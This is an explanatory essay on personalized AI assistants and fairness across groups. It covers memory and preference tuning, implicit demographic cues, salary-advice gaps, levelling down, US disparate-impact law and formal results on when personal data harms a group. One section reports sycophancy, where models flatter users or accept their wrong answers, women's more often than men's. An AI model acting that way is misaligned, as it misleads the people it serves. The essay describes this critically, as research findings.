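# Personalized AI assistants and equal treatment across groups

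## How assistants adapt to a person, and what it means to treat groups equally

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Personalization is any change in an assistant's behaviour that depends on the user, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

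OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, includes an example of memory improving an answer. A user asks what to buy so that an underwater camera can set its flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the general kinds of equipment and leaves the user to work out which items work together. With the user's camera, housing and flash units in memory, it recommends a specific trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will give automatic exposure with both of the user's flash models.

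The details that distinguish one user from another include, or hint at, gender, race, age and class. An assistant that adapts to its users can adapt to these traits too, and some groups may then get worse answers than others, different advice, or less benefit in the end. How much this happens depends on how the assistant adapts, and judging whether it is unfair requires deciding what ought to be equal.

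### Memory, preference tuning and personas

Developers adapt assistants mainly through memory, preference tuning and personas. These methods differ in whether they change the model's weights or only its input. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns one text into another. Ordinarily, all users share the same weights. The input is all the text the model receives when it answers, usually much more than the user typed.

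An assistant's memory changes the input to the model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives this input as I = S + M + q, where S is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), M is the list of memories about the user, and q is the user's question. The plus signs mean that these pieces follow one another in a single text. Without M, the model gives its generic answer, even though its weights are the same.

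Assistants save some memories because the user asks them to. They save others, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains, because the model infers that the information may be useful later. ChatGPT has moved towards automatic memory. OpenAI began with a list of saved notes in 2024 and now runs a background process that summarizes past chats.

Personalization can go wrong at several steps. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, split the process into extracting facts about a user, selecting the relevant ones and using them, and asked people to judge each step on material from real users. A model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French, and from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. Models marked 20–40% more facts as relevant to a new question than people did, and in 54.6%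 of cases people found the personalized answer no better than a generic one.

Models are especially poor at ignoring irrelevant memories. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant memory 86% of the time in one setting, while models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt told them to consider whether the memory applied. So a stored note that reveals a user's religion or background may well affect an answer to an unrelated question. Developers partly control how strong this effect is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two prompts that include the 20 memories most similar to the question. One instructs the model to use them where they help, and the other makes a personalized answer the primary goal.

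Preference tuning changes the model's weights. People compare answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they choose. This usually involves a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much a person would probably like them. Developers usually pool everyone's choices, which isn't strictly personalization because every user gets the same model, fitted to roughly the average rater. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that pooling combines the preferences of users who want formal, casual and technical answers and loses the differences between them. The alternative is to keep each user's preferences separate. To reduce computation, some of the methods that *YNTP-100* (2025) surveys update only a small share of the weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and adjust the probability of each next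 word towards what that user likes, so not every technique fits neatly into either changing the input or changing the weights.

Personas are part of the model's input, and the word has two meanings. It can mean an assistant persona, which is a character or viewpoint for the model to adopt, or a user profile, which describes the person the model is serving. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used both in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. In one experiment they gave the model an assistant persona with the prompt "You are a female", and in others they gave it a user profile with "I am a female". Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) use "persona" to mean the user profile in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. Imitating a woman and advising one are different tasks, so a model that is biased in one may not be biased in the other.

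The routes are also connected. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal users' chats and remembered information to improve its models if a setting allows it. A single conversation can then affect later responses both as a memory in that user's input and as a tiny influence on the weights that all users share.

### Reacting to a group that nobody named

A cue is anything that signals a user's group to the model, such as an explicit statement of age or sex, a first name, a dialect or a taste for certain food. Cues can work even when the user never states their group, because every word in the input shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. The training text contains many associations between groups of people and their names, idioms and hobbies. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term implicit personalization for cases where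 a model deduces a user's background from indirect cues and alters its response.

A user's name can have a slight effect on an assistant's answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined a request for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes interpreted as a field of education and sometimes as a field of engineering. The mix of the two readings changed with the user's stored name, but the difference between names disappeared when the researchers also changed "5" in the request to "some". No single user could have noticed the bias, because it appeared only in the proportions across many answers.

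The topics a person mentions can signal their group, just as a name can. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matching five-turn conversations that differ only in small hints, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and never name the group. Each conversation ends with the same request for five films, so any systematic difference in the films must come from the hints. Even a question with no conversation before it may be enough. *DAIQ* (2025) documents models attributing a gender to the person asking such a question, and warns of "silent personalization". Weeber and colleagues cite a finding by Tonneau and colleagues that dialect changed answers more than names or past conversations did.

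The model responds to a cue by falling back on what is typical. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests how well models pick up preferences that users have only implied in earlier chats. Accuracy was 48.9% when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Personalization therefore works better for people who fit the stereotype of their group.

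Companies can keep explicit group labels out of an assistant's memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an August 2026 announcement, lists race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the topics Claude does not store by default. This removes the most obvious cues to a user's group, but does much less about cues such as a name, a remembered hobby or the way the user writes.

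### One question, two users, three kinds of equality

Suppose Emma and Jack are software engineers with the same degree and experience, and both have an interview for the same job next week. Each asks an assistant, "What salary should I ask for?"

Equal treatment means that the same request gets the same answer whatever group the user belongs to. If Jack and Emma ask the same salary question and the assistant tells Jack $120,000 and Emma $112,000, it is not treating them equally. Sorokovikova and colleagues ran almost the same test on four models from 2024, asking for a salary figure 30 times for each combination of user profile, field and seniority. Of 400 comparisons between profiles, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while about 20 would be expected by chance at the conventional 5% threshold. Figures for women were in many cases substantially lower than for men. On a multiple-choice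 knowledge test, only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the knowledge test introduced the profile with "You are" and the salary question with "I am", but a developer who checked only the knowledge test would have found almost no sign of unequal treatment.

Equal quality allows answers to differ between groups as long as they are equally accurate and useful. Giving every group the same answer can fail this standard. In a medical example from Weeber and colleagues, extreme tiredness with nausea may not be an emergency for most men, but for many women it is a symptom of a heart attack. An assistant that told everyone with these symptoms to lie down and rest would serve women worse than men, even though the advice was the same.

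Salary advice is harder to judge. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, point out that the question has no objectively correct answer, because it depends partly on how aggressive to be. Someone could even defend giving Emma the lower figure. Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2006), in *Social incentives for gender differences in the propensity to initiate negotiations*, found that people who read accounts of job candidates penalized women more than men for starting a negotiation. If Emma faces that penalty, the lower figure might be as good for her as the higher one is for Jack, and the assistant would then provide equal quality but not equal treatment.

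The defence is weaker than it looks, though. FORRT's *Negotiating gender roles*, an entry in a register of replications, records mixed results from a 2026 attempt to repeat a related study on women's fear of such a backlash. Evidence from a real job market also suggests that women can ask for as much as men without being penalised.

That evidence comes from Roussille's *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (2024). It also bears on equal impact, which means that groups end up equally well off as a result of using the assistant. Roussille studied Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where candidates post the salary they want and firms respond with bids. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, and their final offers were 1.4% lower. In 2018 the site began to fill in the salary box for some candidates with the median bid for similar people. The gaps in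 asks, bids and final offers fell to zero, and women received no fewer bids or offers than before. This suggests that giving Emma and Jack the same neutral figure can achieve both equal treatment and equal impact.

A small change in the answer can undo this. Newser's *Will More Data Narrow the Wage Gap?* (2017) describes an earlier experiment on the same site in which candidates saw a range of average salaries. Women placed themselves in the lower half and men with comparable skills in the upper half. If an assistant tells both Emma and Jack "between $110,000 and $130,000", the answer may be equally accurate for both, but if Emma then asks for $115,000 and Jack for $125,000, it has not narrowed the gap.

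Sometimes an assistant's advice cannot close a pay gap. Tadjfar and Wang (2025), in *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, found that women graduating from MIT negotiated as often and as successfully as men but started from lower first offers. Within the same employer and occupation, pay differed by 3%, all of it in bonuses and shares. An assistant that gave Emma and Jack the same sound figure for base salary would not address this difference. It could tell Emma to push harder on shares, giving up equal treatment to try to make outcomes more equal. But in Tadjfar and Wang's model, employers make women low offers because they expect other firms to do so, and no change in workers' behaviour can close the gap. Unequal outcomes alone are therefore weak evidence that an assistant's advice was at fault.

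### Users, other people and rare tastes

Emma and Jack are asking for themselves, so their case concerns what Eloundou and colleagues call first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the person using the assistant. Much of the earlier research on algorithmic fairness dealt with people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. Effects on anyone other than the user are third-party effects, and one chat can raise both concerns. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference for Emily. The quality of the help matters to Lakisha, while the content of the letter matters to Emily. Geiger and colleagues asked ChatGPT the salary question as the new hire and again as the employer, for whom the candidate is a third party, and this switch produced some of the largest gaps in their study.

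Groups can be defined by preferences as well as demographics. A preference minority consists of users whose preferences are rare in the training data, whatever their age, sex or race. People who want blunt two-line answers might be one. Because the members of such a minority are spread across every demographic group, an assistant could serve them all badly while a comparison of women with men showed no difference.

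Serving someone's preferences can also become sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Suggesting vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian is good personalization. But if Emma's past chats show that she considers a $90,000 salary ambitious, and the assistant assures her that it is when similar engineers get $120,000, it reinforces her low expectation. An assistant can also mislead users more crudely, by accepting their wrong answers. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to mark users' answers to test questions, wherever the results differed significantly by gender, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. This treatment is friendlier, but it serves a woman worse when it leaves her mistake uncorrected.

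### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of the experiments above are counterfactual tests, in which researchers ask a model the same question while changing only a cue to the user's identity. If the answers differ by more than the model's ordinary random variation, the cue must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence about equal treatment, but only for the cue tested. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues across 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in 1 combination, an explicit statement in the user's message in 20, and past conversations written by real people, the most natural cue, in 9. A researcher who tested only one cue could have concluded that the same models were nearly even-handed or thoroughly biased, depending on the cue. Swapping names also misses differences in what groups ask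 about and how they write, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not measure how the answers affected people's lives.

Other methods fill some of these gaps. Formal results prove what follows from stated assumptions, but real assistants may not meet those assumptions. Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which films or products to show someone, can draw on long records of behaviour, but these systems produce ranked lists rather than advice. Simulations can build up months of memory quickly, but their users are invented. Zhang and colleagues found that people judged an additional 22% of extracted facts problematic when the conversations were real. Training experiments can show that changing the data or method causes the model to change, at least for people like those who supplied the data. Audits of assistants in use come closest to the service people actually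 get, but they rarely track what happens to users after the chat.

Surveys and trials with real users can record what people want and how their reactions develop, but their design limits what they can detect. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models over time, instructed the models not to speculate about participants' attributes, so its results leave out the effects of a model's guesses about the user.

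## Should an assistant be fitted to individuals or kept even across groups?

Developers who personalize an assistant can aim to serve each user as well as possible by that user's own preferences or interests (the individual target). They can also aim to limit differences between groups in treatment, quality or impact (the group target). Often one change serves both. For example, if an assistant learns to understand a dialect it used to misread, speakers of that dialect get better answers and the gap between them and other users shrinks. The targets conflict when adaptation helps one group much more than another, or when an assistant answers someone according to a guess about that person's group.

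### The argument for fitting the individual

People differ in the style of answer they want from an assistant, such as its length or formality, and in their knowledge, circumstances and values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, describe a tutor that tracks what a student has already learned and legal help that accounts for where the user lives. They add that people can legitimately disagree about values, which strengthens the objection to pooling everyone's ratings.

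That users differ doesn't mean an assistant should adapt to every difference. Some preferences invite sycophancy, which Kirk and colleagues note in models trained on human feedback. Others, like Emma's low salary expectations, may result from disadvantage, and an assistant that served her interests would not defer to them. The case for adapting to users' interests is much stronger, but nobody can measure interests as directly as a developer can measure preferences with a thumbs-up button.

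Kirk and colleagues argue that a shared assistant already suits some groups better than others. They report that five contractors supplied half of the human feedback for one early system, and that about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. Most such workers lived in the United States. When people asked the first system what a wedding looks like, it gave priority to Western customs. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In their view, the shared model already fits particular people whom nobody chose to represent the rest.

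Both systems are older than ChatGPT. A developer could respond to the complaint by recruiting a broader set of raters while still giving everyone the same model, but this would only partly help. If 80% of a perfectly representative pool want one kind of answer and 20% want another, training on their pooled choices will still favour the 80%.

Supporters of fitting assistants to individuals argue that adaptation will help people whom the default assistant fits poorly. Kirk and colleagues mention speakers of creoles and regional dialects, people who write English as a second language, and people with disabilities. The majority already has an assistant that roughly fits, so it should gain less.

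This is the weakest step, because it assumes that adaptation works as well for neglected users as for everyone else. *PersonaMem-v2* showed that models pick up a user's preferences less reliably when those preferences go against a stereotype. Someone whose dialect the model misreads also has to rephrase and correct it more often before it has anything accurate to remember, and Kirk and colleagues worry that marginalized communities will do the most of this unpaid work. It is therefore an empirical question whether the people with the most room for improvement gain the most.

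### The argument for keeping effects even

Supporters of even treatment across groups start with the case where the model knows little about a user. Kirk and colleagues list "essentialism and profiling" among the risks, because a system with little data on one person may borrow from data on people who seem similar. For example, if a new user has a Turkish name and has had only two short chats, the model has almost nothing else to go on.

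A developer can partly defend the guess on the grounds that evidence about the person will gradually replace it, but the early guess can affect the later evidence. Kirk and colleagues point to a familiar problem in recommender systems, where people can only rate the items they have seen. If an assistant keeps suggesting nursing courses to a woman who asks about careers in medicine, her record will fill up with questions about nursing.

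A better reply is that treating everyone alike also involves a guess. An assistant that infers nothing from a user's dialect answers as though the user were typical, which may be further from the truth than a stereotyped guess. The main objection to stereotyped guesses, then, is that the assistant could often do better by asking. Kirk and colleagues quote with approval one of DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow, "do not make assumptions about the user".

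Another claim is that personalization first benefits people who are already well served. Users need internet access, and perhaps a paid subscription, before an assistant can adapt to them. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalization may mainly benefit "tech-savvy users". These are predictions, though some experiments on steering models towards particular groups' opinions have found that gaps widened.

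Even where the prediction is correct, people who gain less still gain, and sometimes they have no grounds for complaint. But Kirk and colleagues describe a case in which access to an assistant is a sign of disadvantage. If assistants give cheap but mediocre medical or legal help, richer people may keep their human experts while poorer people have to make do with the assistant. Usage figures would then make the poorer group look like the main beneficiary.

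Lastly, differences too small for any one user to notice can add up to a large total. Suppose an assistant's salary figures for women are $500 too low on average, which is well within the ordinary spread of its answers. One woman couldn't detect this from her own chats, but if two million women each lose $500 by following the advice, together they lose $1 billion.

The same multiplication applies to benefits. If personalization saves each of 100 million people a few minutes a week, that total is enormous too, so the size of the total can't settle the question. I think the best single reason for having a group target is that users can't tell when another group is getting slightly better advice. They notice when an assistant wastes their time, and they complain or switch to a competitor, but competition won't correct a difference they can't see. Only someone who compares thousands of answers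 can detect it, and that is usually the developer or an outside auditor.

### Four designs for a thousand users

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 1,000 users, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how useful its answers are. The developer can give everyone the same assistant, personalize fully, personalize under a constraint that protects group B, or equalize the two groups' scores.

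| Design | Group A (800 users) | Group B (200 users) | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared assistant | 70 | 60 | 68.0 | 10 |
| Full personalization | 85 | 66 | 81.2 | 19 |
| Constrained | 80 | 74 | 78.8 | 6 |
| Equalized | 66 | 66 | 66.0 | 0 |

Counting every user once, the average for full personalization is (800 × 85 + 200 × 66) / 1,000 = 81.2. A developer who wants the greatest total benefit will choose full personalization. One who cares most about the worst-off group will choose the constrained design, where group B gets 74. One who requires strict equality has to choose the equalized design, even though it has the lowest average of the four.

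Both groups do better with full personalization than with the shared assistant. This meets a minimum condition in some formal work on fair use, that each group benefit from the use of its personal information. But the gap between the groups nearly doubles, from 10 points to 19, so a developer who tracked only the gap would record the change as a setback.

The choice between full personalization and the constrained design is harder, because someone loses either way. Under the constraint, each A user loses 5 points, or 4,000 in all, and each B user gains 8, or 1,600. Preferring the constrained design based on these scores means counting a point for a B user as worth more than 2.5 points for an A user, which may be reasonable if B users start from a worse position. If B made up more than about 38% of users, the same scores would give the constrained design the higher total benefit, so maximizing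 the total tends to neglect small groups because they are small.

All of this assumes that a point means the same thing in both groups. If the scores are satisfaction ratings, A users may just rate more generously, which could account for part of the 19-point gap. Accuracy on questions with known answers is safer to compare.

A group's average can also hide users who score well below it. B's 74 could be the average of 150 users at 80 and 50 users at 56, and those 50 would be worse off than the average B user was with the shared assistant. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses this problem under the name "fairness gerrymandering", where a system can look fair by gender and fair by race while it treats Black women badly. Checking every combination of traits is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added.

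### Levelling down

Compared with full personalization, the equalized design lowers every A user's score by 19 points and leaves group B at 66. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. Whether a design levels down depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the shared assistant, the equalized design raises B from 60 to 66 and lowers A from 70 to 66, so it shifts benefits from one group to the other.

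In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness measures produce levelling down in practice, sometimes by making every group worse off. They attribute this to researchers measuring fairness only by how performance is distributed. By that standard, cutting group A's performance from 85 to 66 is as fair as raising group B's from 66 to 85. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because researchers adopt it without having argued for it, and they propose judging systems by the harms they do to people instead.

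A developer could easily level down by accident. If an audit finds that memory helps group A more than group B, the company might switch memory off for everyone. In the example, this returns all 1,000 users to the shared assistant. Both groups get worse answers, but the change looks like progress because the gap falls from 19 to 10.

Levelling down has one decent defence, which applies when people compete. If Jack and Emma want the same job and his assistant writes him a much better cover letter than hers does, his advantage lowers her chances. Removing it would help her, but a score that rates only the quality of her letter wouldn't reflect that benefit. The defence doesn't apply to recipes or medical advice, where Jack's better answer does Emma no harm.

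### Why the gap exists

Whether group B's lower score is unfair depends partly on its cause. Binns makes a similar point about a dispute over two kinds of fairness measures. Group measures compare statistics, such as the proportion of applicants a model accepts from each group. Individual measures require a model to give similar results to people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task. This requirement is about consistency, while the individual target is about serving each person well. The two kinds of measures seem to conflict when a college tries to admit more people from a disadvantaged group and rejects an applicant who has a higher test score than some of the people it admits.

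Binns thinks the clash between individual and group measures comes from unstated assumptions about why scores differ, and how far people are responsible for the gap. If the college concludes that hardship lowers one group's scores by 100 points on average, it can treat a 1500 from that group as equivalent to a 1600 from the other. This is an individual measure, but it rests on the same assumption as a group measure that equalizes admission rates. If the college decides that the scores differ because of people's free choices, it can compare raw scores, or use a group measure that requires only that the model's predictions be equally reliable for both groups.

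The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 users. If B's score is low because the training data contain little of its dialect, B's members had no say in that, and the developer has good reason to fix it. If many B users have switched memory off to protect their privacy, the gap results partly from their own choice. That choice may not be very free, though, because some groups have more to fear from a leak of their chats.

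Still, Binns's argument doesn't resolve the conflict in the example. Everyone could agree that poor training data explain B's score and still disagree about whether raising it by 8 points is worth losing 2.4 points of average benefit. Answers also aren't scarce in the way college places and loans are, so a good answer for Jack doesn't use up anything that Emma needs. The trade-off arises from limits on what one model or one engineering budget can do, and those limits can change. It makes sense to look for a design that raises B's score without lowering A's before arguing about how much A should give up.

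Binns also considers a more demanding ideal, that people should be judged on their own circumstances and not by generalizing from others. Machine-learning models can't meet it, because they treat people with the same recorded features alike. An assistant that remembers more about a user still generalizes, but from a narrower group. If the user is a woman, for example, it relies on patterns among people who resemble her in twenty ways instead of patterns among women.

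### When different answers are correct

Some generalizations about groups are correct. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize measuring fairness by whether a model ignores group membership. The United States military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. Harm can also depend on the group, since calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one.

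Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions from eight scenarios. They found that difference awareness, the ability to distinguish groups where the distinction matters, is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing methods for reducing bias could weaken it. A developer who trains a model to ignore sex in salary advice may therefore teach it to ignore sex in medicine. They separate questions of fact, questions of value and questions about associations, because each needs its own interpretation and remedy. This division helps with the cases below, which are not from the paper.

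The medical case, in which tiredness and nausea point to a heart attack more often in women, is mainly about facts. Using the patient's sex serves both the individual target and a group target of equal quality, and only strict equal treatment rules it out. But the assistant needs to know the patient's sex, and a first name is an unreliable guide, especially when the user may be asking about someone else. The assistant can ask, or it can tell everyone that these symptoms may mean a heart attack, particularly in women. The second option gives every user the same answer and gives women the warning they need, but it makes the reply slightly longer and perhaps leads to a few unnecessary trips to hospital.

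An assistant advising on what salary to ask for should give equally qualified people the same figure, while adjusting for things like city and seniority. Women earn less on average, so a model that predicts pay may produce a lower figure for a user named Emma than for one named Jack. That prediction might be accurate, but giving it as advice risks helping to bring about the predicted gap, and the evidence that women benefit from asking for less is weak.

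Other adjustments are harder to defend. Suppose Emma's stored history includes two years away from work to care for a child. Employers may well pay less after such a break, and more women than men take one. If the assistant lowers its salary figure because of the break, women as a group get lower figures even though it never uses their sex. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as a choice, the question Binns raises. A sensible assistant could give Emma the full figure and warn her that employers may raise the break in negotiation.

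A user with the surname Nguyen asks where to eat tonight, and the assistant suggests a Vietnamese restaurant because of the name. Suppose that 30% of people with that surname would like Vietnamese food on a given evening, compared with 10% of other users. The suggestion is then three times as likely to be right for this user as for the others, but it is still wrong 70% of the time. One wrong guess does little harm, but the user may get the same guess every week from every assistant, and people differ in how they feel about that. If the user has often asked about Vietnamese restaurants, the same suggestion is unobjectionable because it is based on what this person did. Without that history, asking "What do you feel like?" takes almost no effort.

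### What developers and the law require

Kirk and colleagues propose a hierarchy for who decides these matters. The company that provides the model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. Within that limit, the provider or a company that builds an application with the model can add further restrictions and requirements. Users can then tailor whatever remains. The scheme works well for responses that are bad in themselves, such as hate speech. It is less suited to differences between groups, because telling Emma $112,000 is a problem only in comparison with Jack's $120,000, and a rule about types of response won't cover that. A developer would need a further rule about how answers vary across users.

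OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a rule of roughly this kind. Its fairness section is at the "root" level, which neither users nor outside developers can override. When a model helps someone make a decision, it should not discriminate by demographic details or protected traits "unless legally or contextually required", and it should apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score for a proof by a student named Mike, and then for an identical proof by Maria. Both should get 5 out of 5, and a 4.5 for Maria would break the rule. The example concerns a third-party effect, because the students being graded are not the user, but the general wording also covers advice to users about their own decisions.

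The word "required" sets a fairly strict standard. Considering sex in the heart attack case plausibly meets it, but guessing a dinner preference from a surname does not. OpenAI also allows for difference awareness, since the model should answer a question about average test scores by ethnicity rather than refuse. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization may override only "guidelines", the lowest level of instruction, which covers matters like default style, so a memory may make answers shorter or more casual but may not suspend the fairness rule.

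OpenAI deliberately treats one group, teenagers, differently. It added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and extended its guidance on teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the fairness rule in either update. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the rule is evidence of what the company intends, not of what users get. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for publishing the rules, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does. Emma can appeal to the published rule, but she can't tell whether the model followed it without seeing Jack's answers.

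Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority over all its other guidance. By default, the company keeps traits such as gender identity out of Claude's memory. This reduces the risk in the salary and restaurant cases, but in the medical case Claude may lack a relevant fact unless it asks.

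American law draws a related distinction between disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy hurts one group more than another. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, explains that workers bringing an impact case had to tie a significant disparity to a specific policy. If the employer then showed that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, the workers had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. The federal government is now abandoning this approach. An executive order of April 2025 asked agencies not to enforce disparate-impact rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that such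 liability should reach only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The Education Department dropped the standard from its rules on race and national origin in July, as Ma (2026) reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the main federal agency for job discrimination has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its own guidelines. These steps change what agencies enforce but do not repeal the underlying statutes. Still, a company whose assistant gives everyone the same advice, with worse results for one group, now has much less to fear from federal regulators than one whose assistant deliberately gives women lower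 salary figures.

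## Formal results on when personal information makes a group worse off

In the example with 1,000 users, full personalization helped both groups but widened the gap between them. Personalization can also leave a group worse off than if the developer had used no personal information, even when the information is accurate. The clearest formal work on how this happens deals with medical models that predict one thing, such as whether a patient has a disease, from a fixed list of facts.

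### Two conditions for fair use

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, compare a generic model, which uses ordinary facts such as symptoms, with a personalized model, which also uses traits such as age group and sex. Training makes each model's average error over all patients as low as possible. For a group g, such as women over 60,

gain of g = error of the generic model on g − error of the personalized model on g.

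Suriyakumar and colleagues call the use of these traits fair if two conditions hold for every group:

- The group does no worse than under the generic model, so its gain is zero or more.
- The group would do no better if the model treated its members as some other group.

Patients have a reason to report their traits truthfully only if both conditions hold. Suppose a form has an optional question about sex, and anyone who leaves it blank gets the generic model. If women face a 20% error rate with the generic model and 25% when they answer, a woman who wants an accurate prediction should leave it blank. The first condition excludes this case. If women instead face 30% error with the generic model, 25% when they answer truthfully and 20% when they tick "male", the first condition holds, but women have a reason to lie. Only the second condition excludes that. When both hold, telling the truth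 gives the lowest expected error.

People may still withhold personal information, for example if a slightly better prediction isn't worth revealing that they have HIV. The conditions also concern group averages, so they don't guarantee anything for an individual woman whose case is unusual. They don't require equal accuracy, so they give a developer no reason to make predictions less accurate for one group to match another.

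### How a better model can hurt a group

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained both kinds of model to screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. The table shows errors on the training data, with gains in percentage points.

| Group | Patients | Generic error | Personalized error | Gain |
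|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

Overall, the personalized model makes about ten fewer mistakes. It makes about five fewer each for women under 30 and men over 60, but about three more for women over 60. Men under 30 get roughly one extra mistake, so that row alone is weak evidence of harm. But on patients the models had not seen, the same method of personalizing raised overall error from 33.2% to 34.2%, and no group gained.

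An invented example with 101 people shows how personal information can make a group worse off. Everyone within a group has the same true result, and the models receive no other information about them.

| Group | People | True result | Generic errors | Personalized errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
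| Older men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The generic model can't distinguish between people, so it predicts "negative", the slightly more common result, for everyone. The personalized model adds one number for sex and another for age to a fixed starting number, and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. Young men and older women together include each sex and each age group once, as do young women and older men, so the two pairs have the same combined score. If young men and older women both score above zero, as they should, that combined score is positive, so young women or older men must also score above zero. At least one group therefore gets the wrong prediction, and the model makes the fewest errors when that is the smallest group, the 24 young women.

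Both conditions fail for them. A young woman would get the right prediction by withholding her traits or by claiming to be an older man.

Giving the model a separate number for each combination of age and sex fixes the problem in this case. More generally, Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that both conditions hold on the training data if the personalized model does as well on each group as the best model for that group. Training a separate model for each group is one way to achieve this, but each model then learns from fewer people. In the apnoea data, separate models cut overall error on new patients to 26.2%, but one group's error was 7.8 percentage points higher than with the generic model.

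To see how common violations are, they tested models on six clinical datasets, for tasks such as predicting heart disease or death in intensive care. With the standard method, logistic regression with one weight per trait, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in four of the six datasets when they measured error. The same was true in five of the six when they measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, and in five when they measured how closely its predicted risks matched actual outcomes. None of the personalization methods they tested avoided violations in every case.

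These counts are less reliable than they look, because the significance threshold was a lenient 10% and the smallest dataset had 181 patients, with a fifth set aside for testing, or about nine per group. Still, some of the losses were large. In another dataset, of kidney patients, the error rate for men whose recorded race was "other" would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points if they had reported any other race.

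### Opting out, and checking who gains

If a trait makes predictions worse for some people, they could decline to share it. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, design systems that tell people how much accuracy they can expect to gain from reporting a trait and use a generic model for anyone who opts out. In their version of the four-group example, this reduces the errors from 24 to zero. Opting out works only if the system doesn't guess the missing trait. If it correctly guesses that someone who left the form blank is a young woman, she gets the same wrong prediction as if she had filled it in.

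*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models a market in which competing companies commit to rules for how their AI models will converse with users. Under a condition relating the goals of users and companies, every user does as well as they would with a model that fully shares their goals, even if no company fully shares them. If companies can't tailor their models to individuals, the guarantee needs a stronger condition. This supports personalization in theory, but the result describes an equilibrium in which users choose well between models, which is doubtful when they can't see other people's answers.

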